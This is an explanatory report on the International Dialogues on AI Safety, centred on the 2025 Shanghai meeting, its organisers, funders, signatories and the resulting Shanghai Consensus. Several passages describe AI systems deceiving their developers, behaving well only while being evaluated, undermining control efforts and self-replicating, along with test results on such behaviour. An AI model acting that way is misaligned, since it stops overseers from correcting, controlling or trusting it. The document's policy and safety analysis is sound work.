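# The 2025 International Dialogue on AI Safety in Shanghai: organisers, setting and timing

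## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

From 22 to 25 July 2025, senior computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Shanghai. They signed a statement on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, which became known as the Shanghai Consensus. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, ran the meeting with two Shanghai research institutes. The meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small closed meetings that began near Oxford in October 2023 and held its fifth session in London in April 2026.

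An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour, so a system can pick up aims that nobody chose. If such a system were also capable enough to resist interference, the result could be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. A red line is a behaviour or capability that AI systems must never show, whoever builds them, such as copying themselves without human permission.

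IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, meaning talks between people from different countries who do not speak for their governments. (Official negotiations are track one.) *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) notes that track-two participants can still keep close professional contacts with officials, so long as everyone understands that they are speaking personally. *Topics for track IIs*, also published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses "track 1.5" for unofficial talks that some government officials attend.

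### Why scientists opened a channel

Fynn Heide, the third author of the 2023 report, helped develop the first dialogue and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* by FAR.AI, a Californian research nonprofit. The 2023 report discusses dialogues of this kind in general, but it is the closest thing to a published rationale for the series.

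Guest and colleagues note that the United States and China are both among the leaders in building powerful AI, but that their relations are so strained that information about safety is unlikely to pass between them by default. Each side may then hold back from burdensome precautions because it expects the other to take none. If experts from both countries say publicly that they are worried about the same dangers, each side has less reason to expect this. Guest and colleagues add that international networks of experts seem to have helped with nuclear arms control, and that talks among scientists could help lead to agreements between states.

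The report also describes how such meetings could do harm. Outsiders might accuse participants of consorting with an adversary, and officials might resent what looks like private foreign policy. Participants might also give away technical insights that help a rival build stronger systems. The report therefore advises organisers to invite people from third countries, keep to conceptual questions, keep confidential who said what, and consider publishing a summary afterwards. Organisers cannot remedy one further difficulty, which is that participants from Chinese institutions will on average be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. This may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it.

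The Pugwash Conferences had a similar imbalance, since Soviet scientists were closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs. Pugwash is the precedent that supporters of IDAIS cite most directly. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels traces it from the 1955 manifesto of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell to a first conference of about thirty scientists in Nova Scotia in 1957, and credits it with influencing several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so he is not a detached observer.

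Four scientists convened the first meeting, and IDAIS counts them as its founders. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He chairs an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Andrew Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the Chinese organisers of the 2025 meeting. The University of Oxford (2024) describes him as China's first Turing Award winner. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent Western guest in Shanghai, was not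 a founder and did not sign the first statement; his name appears from the Beijing meeting onwards.

Besides Shanghai, the series has met four times.

| Meeting | Venue | Organisers | Main point of the statement | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated regulation and research to prevent uncontrolled AI development | None |
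| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines | Senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | Policymakers, including a former president of Ireland |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

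### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Published accounts disagree about when and where the series began. The IDAIS website dates the first meeting to 31 October 2023, and FAR.AI repeats the date, but that was the day of the announcement. The press release issued that day, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), puts the event "earlier this month", and Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives the dates as 18 to 20 October. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives the same dates. Gardels places the meeting at Bletchley Park, apparently confusing it with the UK government's AI Safety Summit, which met there on 1 and 2 November. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released their statement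 on the eve of the summit.

Tsinghua AIR counted more than 20 attendees, only some of whom signed. The published list has 19 names, including two organisers, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. A list of signatories in this series is therefore not a reliable record of who attended.

The statement warned that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. It asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the companies building the most advanced ones. It also said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories wanted red lines, which they did not specify. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and developers would have to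 satisfy regulators beforehand that this would not happen. CHAI's account does not mention any meeting with officials, though informing talks between governments was one of the stated purposes.

### Beijing and Venice, 2024

The Beijing meeting supplied the missing list of red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. It also says that systems should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. The fifth red line forbids a system from consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four. Without this rule, a system might pass a safety test only by hiding what it can do. The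 Shanghai meeting took up this problem sixteen months later.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are too vague for an inspector to apply as they stand. The signatories acknowledged this and called for methods of turning the red lines into tests before there was any real danger of systems crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers. They proposed enforcement through trade, with a country's access to global markets depending on an international audit of its AI rules.

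AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers. IAPS considers this notable because it knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from the heads of American ones. No representative of a leading Western AI company signed. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024).

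The first reported contact with government also took place in Beijing. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Partnering with the Beijing Academy of AI may have helped, since Guest and colleagues describe it as a quasi-governmental body that receives money from the central government and the city. FAR.AI writes that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own account and it names none of the officials. The only person it names from that day's meetings is Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

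Six months later the series moved to Venice, where the task was to work out how to enforce the red lines. The sources again differ slightly on the dates. IDAIS gives 5 to 8 September, while FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* gives 6 to 8 September. Both describe a three-day event, so the extra day was probably for arrivals.

The Venice statement's main claim was that AI safety is a "global public good", something that benefits every country but that no country has enough reason to provide alone. The Ditchley statement had used the same phrase eleven months earlier, although Gardels presents the Venice statement as the first consensus of its kind between scientists from East and West. The Venice statement added specific mechanisms. States would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be coming close to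 a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned and documented demonstration that the system's design makes harm improbable, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. An international body would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including the registration of models.

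The remaining proposal dealt with mistrust between governments. The signatories wanted independent funds to pay for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to check a developer's claims about its system, and perhaps another state's claims, without exposing secrets. Possible tools ranged from outside audits to mechanisms built into AI chips. These were research aims in 2024, but much of the framework depended on them, because conditions on market access would have little effect if nobody could tell who was complying.

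Policymakers joined the latter part of the Venice programme and received the statement directly. One of them, former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed it, as did Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of Singapore's government agency for digital industry and media. Because a serving official signed, Venice was closer to track 1.5 than to strict track two.

By the time the organisers began planning the Shanghai meeting, they had a working format. Experts talked in private for a day or more, signed a joint statement, and then presented it to influential people. The presentation had been part of the format only since the Beijing meeting. Its audience in China was made up of Chinese officials and executives, while in Venice it was a mixed group that included retired leaders. IDAIS publishes the statements and short accounts of the topics discussed, but no record of who argued what.

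It is much less clear whether those audiences acted on what they heard. Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of the series, said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations, but he did not name any. ITU's report places the Ditchley and Beijing statements among track-two initiatives that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". This evidence is less independent than it appears, because the report cites a 2025 paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum. It is also hard to credit any single series with a shift in official thinking, because IDAIS is one of many channels. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports Concordia AI's count of 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West.

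### London, April 2026

The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London nine months after Shanghai, focused on how people might misuse AI, whereas earlier statements had dealt largely with what AI systems might do of their own accord. Its full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that, on current trends, groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They judged some damage already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, as AI enabled people without the expertise to design dangerous pathogens.

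Two of the Beijing red lines had covered related risks, but the cyber one applied only to attacks that a system carries out autonomously. In London the signatories were concerned about human attackers with better tools, so they proposed different remedies. They called on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to write this into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted trusted defenders to get early access to powerful models so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them. On biological risks, the signatories asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and for developers to filter the most hazardous knowledge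 from the training data for open-weight models.

The London statement still listed loss of control among the broader risks ahead. The signatories, who had referred to "leading AI nations" at Ditchley, now wrote that the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate.

Neither Tsinghua AIR nor Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English account from Yao's institute, mentions a presentation to officials, but governments were taking up a similar topic. Ahead of a summit between the two countries in 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that official talks on AI would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, as AI Safety in China reported. The scientists had the same concern that year, though neither Tsinghua account connects the two.

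## The three organisers

The Shanghai meeting had two Chinese partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas the 2024 Beijing dialogue had one. Published accounts differ on how the two institutes shared the role of host with the Safe AI Forum (SAIF). According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, SAIF hosted the event "in partnership with" them. Gu Yu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, lists all three as hosts, in the order Qi Zhi, SAIF and the laboratory. The report's term for host, *zhuban*, normally refers to the bodies with overall responsibility for an event rather than those that handle the logistics.

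These accounts are compatible, since SAIF runs the series and the Chinese institutes are based in Shanghai. But the English account gives the impression of an American nonprofit with local partners, and the Chinese one of a Shanghai institute with a foreign co-host. For the series as a whole, even Yao's own institute, Tsinghua IIIS, calls SAIF "the organizer of IDAIS" in its account of the London meeting. Neither account of the Shanghai meeting covers who chose the guests, drafted the statement or paid, so the order of the names is weak evidence of who was in charge.

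### The Safe AI Forum

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded SAIF in late 2023. Heide had studied Chinese technology policy at several research firms and institutes, then Chinese AI progress and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. McGurk came from Meta, where, according to *Conor McGurk*, he led engineers working on data transparency and academic partnerships.

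At first SAIF had no charitable status of its own, so FAR.AI, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor and received donations on its behalf. FAR.AI announced the end of this arrangement on 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and wrote that both sides had always intended it to be temporary. SAIF had therefore been independent for less than three months when the Shanghai meeting began. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity, which left one formal link between the two organisations.

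Another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts the split in the second half of 2024. Grant records suggest that it happened in stages, and that SAIF could hold its own money some time before it finished taking over its activities from FAR.AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists two grants for 2024. FAR.AI received one on SAIF's behalf, and the other went directly to SAIF under its legal name, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute.

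Its other four published grants come from two American sources. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, reports that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended two of them. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the other two.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
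| Open Philanthropy | No date given | $1,167,513 (two grants) | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 2024 | $580,000 | General support of SAIF |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

These grants total about $2.7 million, of which donors reserved $950,000 for the dialogues. The rest could also go to SAIF's other work, which it describes as research on AI governance, advice to other nonprofits, and workshops. The 2025 Packard grant is the only one from the year of the Shanghai meeting that was earmarked for IDAIS. It ran for twelve months, so it may also have paid for some of the preparations for London. Neither the cost of the Shanghai meeting nor how the three organisers divided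 it appears to be public.

Unusually, SAIF did not apply for the $500,000 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* explains that the committee, made up of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters, approaches organisations that it thinks could advance its priorities. Tallinn has also funded organisations where several Western signatories of the Shanghai Consensus worked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4 million in 2024 for Mila, the Montréal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and $311,000 in 2025 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager directs. It also lists several grants to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, signed too. These grants are not evidence that donors influenced the statement.

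### The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Andrew Yao is president of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his Chinese given name. He is also one of the four founders of IDAIS, so SAIF was working with an institute whose president was already involved in the dialogues.

The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality lists Qi Zhi among the 36 "new-type research and development institutions" it had registered. This administrative category does not establish whether Qi Zhi is legally a public institution, a private nonprofit or a company. According to the commission, such institutions build teams around leading scientists and are reviewed against milestones. They can receive stable funding for three to five years, with a list of forbidden uses instead of detailed spending rules. The commission does not say how much Qi Zhi receives. Because the city registers and assesses it, Qi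 Zhi is not independent of government in the way that an American nonprofit with private donors is.

The institute works mainly in fields other than safety. The commission highlights the institute's work on privacy-preserving computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and medicine, with partners such as Huawei, Tencent and the carmaker Li Auto. The institute also trains doctoral students with four Shanghai universities.

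The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute's most visible contribution to the dialogue was Yao's personal standing. According to the institute, Yao invited Geoffrey Hinton to Shanghai for both the closed dialogue and the public World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), on Hinton's first visit to the city. A Chinese colleague had therefore invited the best-known Western guest, which fits Huanqiu's decision to put Qi Zhi first. The institute also held a forum at WAIC on 27 July about AI in other sciences, which drew more than 700 people in person and more than 8,000 online.

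Yao's relationship with SAIF continued after the meeting. Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026 for a joint seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua IIIS. In its description of SAIF, Fudan University in Shanghai names only Yao and Bengio among the scientists the organisation brings together.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The third organiser, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is larger and closer to the centre of Chinese AI development. It debuted at WAIC in 2020. *Profile*, from the German China research institute MERICS, describes it as state-backed and places it in the same broad category of new research institutions as Qi Zhi. MERICS argues that such laboratories are at the forefront of advanced AI development in China, whereas large companies lead in the United States. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, took over in July 2024. He had been chief scientist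 of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an IAPS paper, says the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, but names it as one of the most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes because of its technical work. One of its tests, SALAD-Bench, checks whether a language model will produce toxic content, manipulate people, or help a user with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Another, FLAMES, measures how well a model's answers fit human values. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.

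Zhou is best known in this field for the "AI-45° Law", a principle he proposed at WAIC in 2024. He argues that development should follow a 45-degree line on a graph with a system's performance on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical one, so that safety advances in step with capability. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that development may leave the line briefly but should not stay on either side for long. Capability has outrun safety when development is below the line, and Zhou believes that caution holds back progress and industrial use when it is above.

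The law is better understood as a statement of priorities than a measurement, because safety and performance have no common unit and the angle of a line on a graph depends on the chosen scales. It is also hard to reconcile with the absolute red lines that the dialogues had promoted since 2024, because a rule about balance would in principle allow a system of any capability as long as safety had kept pace.

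The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published with Concordia AI in July 2025, the same month as the dialogue, combines red lines with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like the thresholds in the Venice statement. In a companion report, researchers tested 18 models for dangers including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-replication. With this work, the laboratory made a first attempt to turn red lines into tests, as the Beijing signatories had called for.

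Much of the laboratory's safety work is more ordinary. Xinhua Silk Road, a service of China's state news agency, describes students there asking models about the "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, which does not exist, to see whether the models notice. According to the article, they did not, but it is a promotional piece that gives no scores and does not name the models. It also reports that nearly a hundred models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform and that more than 200 companies in Shanghai had received its safety training. The article's examples mostly concern reliability, which matters a great deal in a hospital but is a different problem from keeping control of a system that deceives people. The laboratory had also addressed the problem of control at an earlier dialogue in the series, in Venice, where Zhou gave a talk on its safety research and two of its scientists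 signed the statement.

### CnAISDA and the state

Both Chinese hosts helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to study and test advanced models, and other countries followed. China was absent when the institutes of nine countries and the EU first met as a network in November 2024. MERICS noted speculation about whether China would choose one institution for this work or link several, and China chose to link several. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that calls CnAISDA China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes.

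The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua describes CnAISDA as a place where Chinese institutions can talk and work with AI safety researchers in other countries. It names eight of the founding institutions. They include the two Shanghai hosts, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI, so every Chinese institution that has co-hosted an IDAIS meeting is also a founder of CnAISDA. Another founder is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

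Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai and Xu Wei all have ties to CnAISDA and either attended the Shanghai dialogue or signed its statement. Fu is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xue directs the Tsinghua institute that describes the network, Wei heads the AI institute at CAICT, and Xu is a principal investigator at Qi Zhi. IDAIS names Zhou among the prominent attendees but not among the signatories, who include two researchers from his laboratory.

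These ties help explain how the scientists in Shanghai could present their statement to senior Chinese officials after the discussions. A small American nonprofit would probably have struggled to arrange that alone. The best-documented contact that week came on 24 July, the third day of the dialogue, when Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) presents them as guests of WAIC, so the dialogue's organisers may have had little to do with the meeting.

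The same ties make the statement harder to interpret, as Guest and colleagues had warned in 2023. When an employee of a ministry's think tank signs a warning about AI, outsiders cannot easily separate scientific judgement from what the government will tolerate. Yet they can also learn more about what the government accepts from that signature than from an independent academic's, because staff of state-backed institutions are unlikely to sign a claim that their government strongly opposes. The Shanghai Consensus is therefore reasonable evidence that officials found warnings about deceptive AI acceptable, but much weaker evidence that they shared the concern or meant to act on it.

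The American side had no equivalent connection. SAIF's published funding comes from private donors, and no signatory is listed as an employee of the US government or its AI safety institute. The organisers were better placed to convey the scientists' message to Chinese officials than to American ones.

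## The meeting of 22–25 July 2025

The dialogue ran from Tuesday to Friday, and WAIC opened the next morning. Afterwards the organisers published a short account, a statement in English and Chinese, and a list of signatories. Neither the venue nor the agenda appears to be public. IDAIS names the buildings used for the Oxford, Beijing and Venice meetings, but gives only the city for this one. Neither Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the week of WAIC, nor the Chinese press names a venue.

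### How the meeting ran

According to IDAIS, the discussions centred on AI deception and the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. Deception here means that a system misleads the people who build or supervise it about what it is doing or what it can do. This is directly relevant to loss of control because developers rely on testing and monitoring to find out whether a system needs correcting.

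The participants discussed technical and governance strategies for preventing and correcting such behaviour. They then agreed on a statement and presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. For the Venice meeting, IDAIS lists sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. It gives no similar list for Shanghai, so outsiders cannot tell who gave talks, which experiments the scientists examined, or how they divided their time between science and policy.

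It is also unclear how the participants wrote the statement. In London the following year, experts drafted and signed their text during a three-day meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS. The Shanghai participants may have done the same, but they probably started from a draft, since four days is a short time for a group of this size to write and agree on a text.

Press reports disagree about when they finished drafting. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), an interview with Andrew Yao for the Shanghai business news service Yicai, places the drafting "during the WAIC". *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), which Yicai published the same day, reports that Geoffrey Hinton signed before his conference speech on 26 July. The earlier date is more likely because it fits the organisers' dates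 for the dialogue. Jin may have used "WAIC" loosely for the whole week of events.

### The signatories

The IDAIS site lists 32 signatories. Fifteen were based in China and 17 elsewhere, judging by the location of the institution listed beside each name. Four have no institution listed, and this count places Fu Ying in China and Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel elsewhere. Counting by nationality might give a different balance, but the list does not record it. Chen Xin, for example, counts as based elsewhere because he was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich.

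The table below sorts the signatories by their main role and counts each person once. Anyone with a post at one of the three organisers appears in the first row, even if they also hold a university chair.

| Group | Signatories | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' own people | Andrew Yao, Xu Wei, He Tianxing (Qi Zhi); Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan (SAIF) | 5 | 3 |
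| Other scientists at universities | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Chen Xin, Ya-Qin Zhang, Pan Xudong | 2 | 5 |
| Governance scholars | Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2 | 3 |
| Company staff | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Zhu Yibo (Stepfun), Tian Tian (RealAI) | 2 | 1 |
| Heads of AI safety organisations | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | 1 | 2 |
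| Ministry think tank | Wei Kai, Hu Naying (CAICT) | 2 | 0 |
| Former diplomats | Fu Ying, Dan Baer | 1 | 1 |
| No institution given | Benjamin Prud'homme, Maria Eitel | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 15 | 17 |

Eight of the 32 signatures therefore came from the bodies that ran the event, or nine counting Gleave, who sat on SAIF's board. Yao would have been an obvious signatory wherever the meeting took place, but the three SAIF employees mostly make the list longer. The list is more useful as a record of who signed the text than as a measure of how much support it had.

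The companies developing the most advanced AI were thinly represented. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who also teaches at New York University, was the only employee of a leading Western developer. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft signed. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI, but his main post was at a nonprofit. On the Chinese side, Zhu was a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had no signatories. Senior people from Zhipu AI had signed both of the 2024 statements, and ByteDance's head of research had signed the one from Beijing, so Chinese developers were less well represented in Shanghai than before. Some of their executives may have heard the statement presented, since IDAIS mentions a meeting with unnamed company leaders.

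The only signatories who might count as serving government officials were two employees of CAICT, a think tank that belongs to a Chinese ministry. The Venice signatories had included the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, who had also signed in Beijing, and a senior official from another Singaporean agency. Outside China, every institution on the Shanghai list is in the United States, Canada, Britain or Switzerland. None is in India, Japan, South Korea, the European Union, Africa or Latin America, although the statement calls for action by the whole international community.

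### Attending and signing

Seven of the eight prominent attendees that IDAIS names signed the statement. The exception was Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No explanation has been published. He may have disagreed with part of the text, preferred not to commit his laboratory, or missed the signing. Two of his researchers signed, so the laboratory evidently had no general objection.

Bengio signed without travelling to Shanghai. Gu's report for Huanqiu lists him as a remote participant, which may be why IDAIS leaves him out of its list of prominent attendees. Concordia AI adds that its chief executive, Tse, took part. Together these accounts name ten participants, nine of whom signed. The other 23 signatories are recorded only as having signed, although the SAIF staff among them were presumably there as organisers. It is harder to tell how many people attended without signing, because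 nobody has published a list of them.

Press reports give fewer signatories than the 32 on the published list. Jin and Qian write that Hinton signed with "over 20 AI industry experts", though few people on the list fit that description. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) gives the number of other signatories as 20. Both figures most likely come from a Chinese phrase meaning "twenty-odd", which Pandaily may have rounded. Tsinghua AIR had used such a phrase for the attendance at the first dialogue. It normally means 21 to 29 people, which is still fewer than 32. Reporters may have left out the organisers' staff, since removing the eight people in the first row of the table leaves 24 signatories. Some people may also have signed after the first announcement. The published list is the better source because it can be checked name by name.

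### The Shanghai Consensus

The statement's Chinese title translates as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human well-being". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the statement's description of loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" and creating catastrophic and existential risks. The signatories see growing evidence that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape. They also claim that some existing systems have shown both the "capability and propensity" to work against their creators' attempts to keep them safe and under control. A propensity is something a system tends to do when it has the chance. According to IDAIS, the statement supports this claim with several examples and case studies.

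The signatories ask developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They ask the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also call for research on "safe-by-design" systems, which would be built to be safe from the start instead of having protections added to a finished model.

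The claim about deception complicates the first request. If a model can recognise an evaluation and behave well until it ends, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. Monitoring after release helps because the model then faces real tasks, but by then it can also cause real harm. This gives the signatories a reason to ask for safe-by-design research as well, since developers would not need to detect behaviour that a system's design rules out. That research is a long-term aim, whereas developers could expand testing straight away.

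Verification has a similar problem. The Beijing red lines used terms too loose for an inspector to apply, and the word "verifiable" was a response to this. Concordia AI describes the new red lines as behavioural, meaning they restrict what a system does. An inspector can test for a forbidden act such as unauthorised self-copying, but not finding it shows only that the system did not do it under the test conditions.

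In Concordia AI's view, much of the statement repeats earlier ones, and the main change is the claim about present systems. It argues that the new wording suggests greater urgency because the previous statements described the risks as largely in the future. At Ditchley, the scientists had indeed warned of a threat to humanity's existence in the coming decades, and in the Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they expected systems to surpass human intelligence on a similar timescale. The change is limited, though, because the signatories wrote only that some systems already undermine control efforts and still described a system escaping control as a future danger.

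Gu instead presents the statement as the first call on governments and researchers worldwide to ensure the alignment and human control of advanced AI, and Jin repeats the claim. It may be true of that exact wording, but the series had aimed to prevent uncontrolled AI from the beginning. Gu also says that the Beijing statement was about restraining the industry and preventing misuse, while the Shanghai statement was about alignment and control, although the Beijing red lines had already covered self-replication and deception. According to Gu, the Shanghai signatories also warned that criminals might exploit systems more intelligent than people. IDAIS's English summary omits this warning and focuses on what AI systems might do themselves.

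### How far the two sides agreed

Concordia AI concludes that the meeting "reflects a growing consensus among leading Chinese and international experts" on extreme risks. Its chief executive signed the statement, so this is a participant's assessment, but the four lists of signatories give it some support. Eleven of the 32 signatories had not signed any earlier IDAIS statement, and eight of those 11 were based in China, including the two CAICT employees and the co-founder of Stepfun. The number of Chinese experts willing to endorse such warnings had therefore grown.

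The other 21, however, had signed before, so their agreement was already on record. Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed all three earlier statements but not this one. They may have been busy or not invited, and without an attendance list, the missing signatures are not evidence of disagreement.

People who accept an invitation to a dialogue on extreme risks probably already take those risks seriously, so agreement among the signatories is weak evidence about the views of Chinese or Western scientists in general. Many of the Chinese signatories also came from the institutions behind CnAISDA. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expect that network to face "substantial domestic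 challenges".

The closed format has a similar drawback. Participants can admit doubts or drop objections in private without embarrassment at home, which makes it easier to agree on a joint text. But outsiders see only the points that everyone accepted, so they cannot tell whether the Chinese and Western participants ever divided along national lines, or which proposals the group dropped to get everyone to sign. For instance, an international body that verifies red lines would need access to developers in both countries, but scientists can endorse the idea without settling whom either government would let in.

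Broad terms also make agreement easier. Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control across policy documents and research papers. Some writers count only cases with no clear way to regain control, while others include failures that people could reverse. The Shanghai definition can be read either way, so two people could sign it with quite different events in mind. Stix and colleagues warn that such vagueness may lead to false alarms and make real warning signs harder to recognise. The Chinese text is also ambiguous because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

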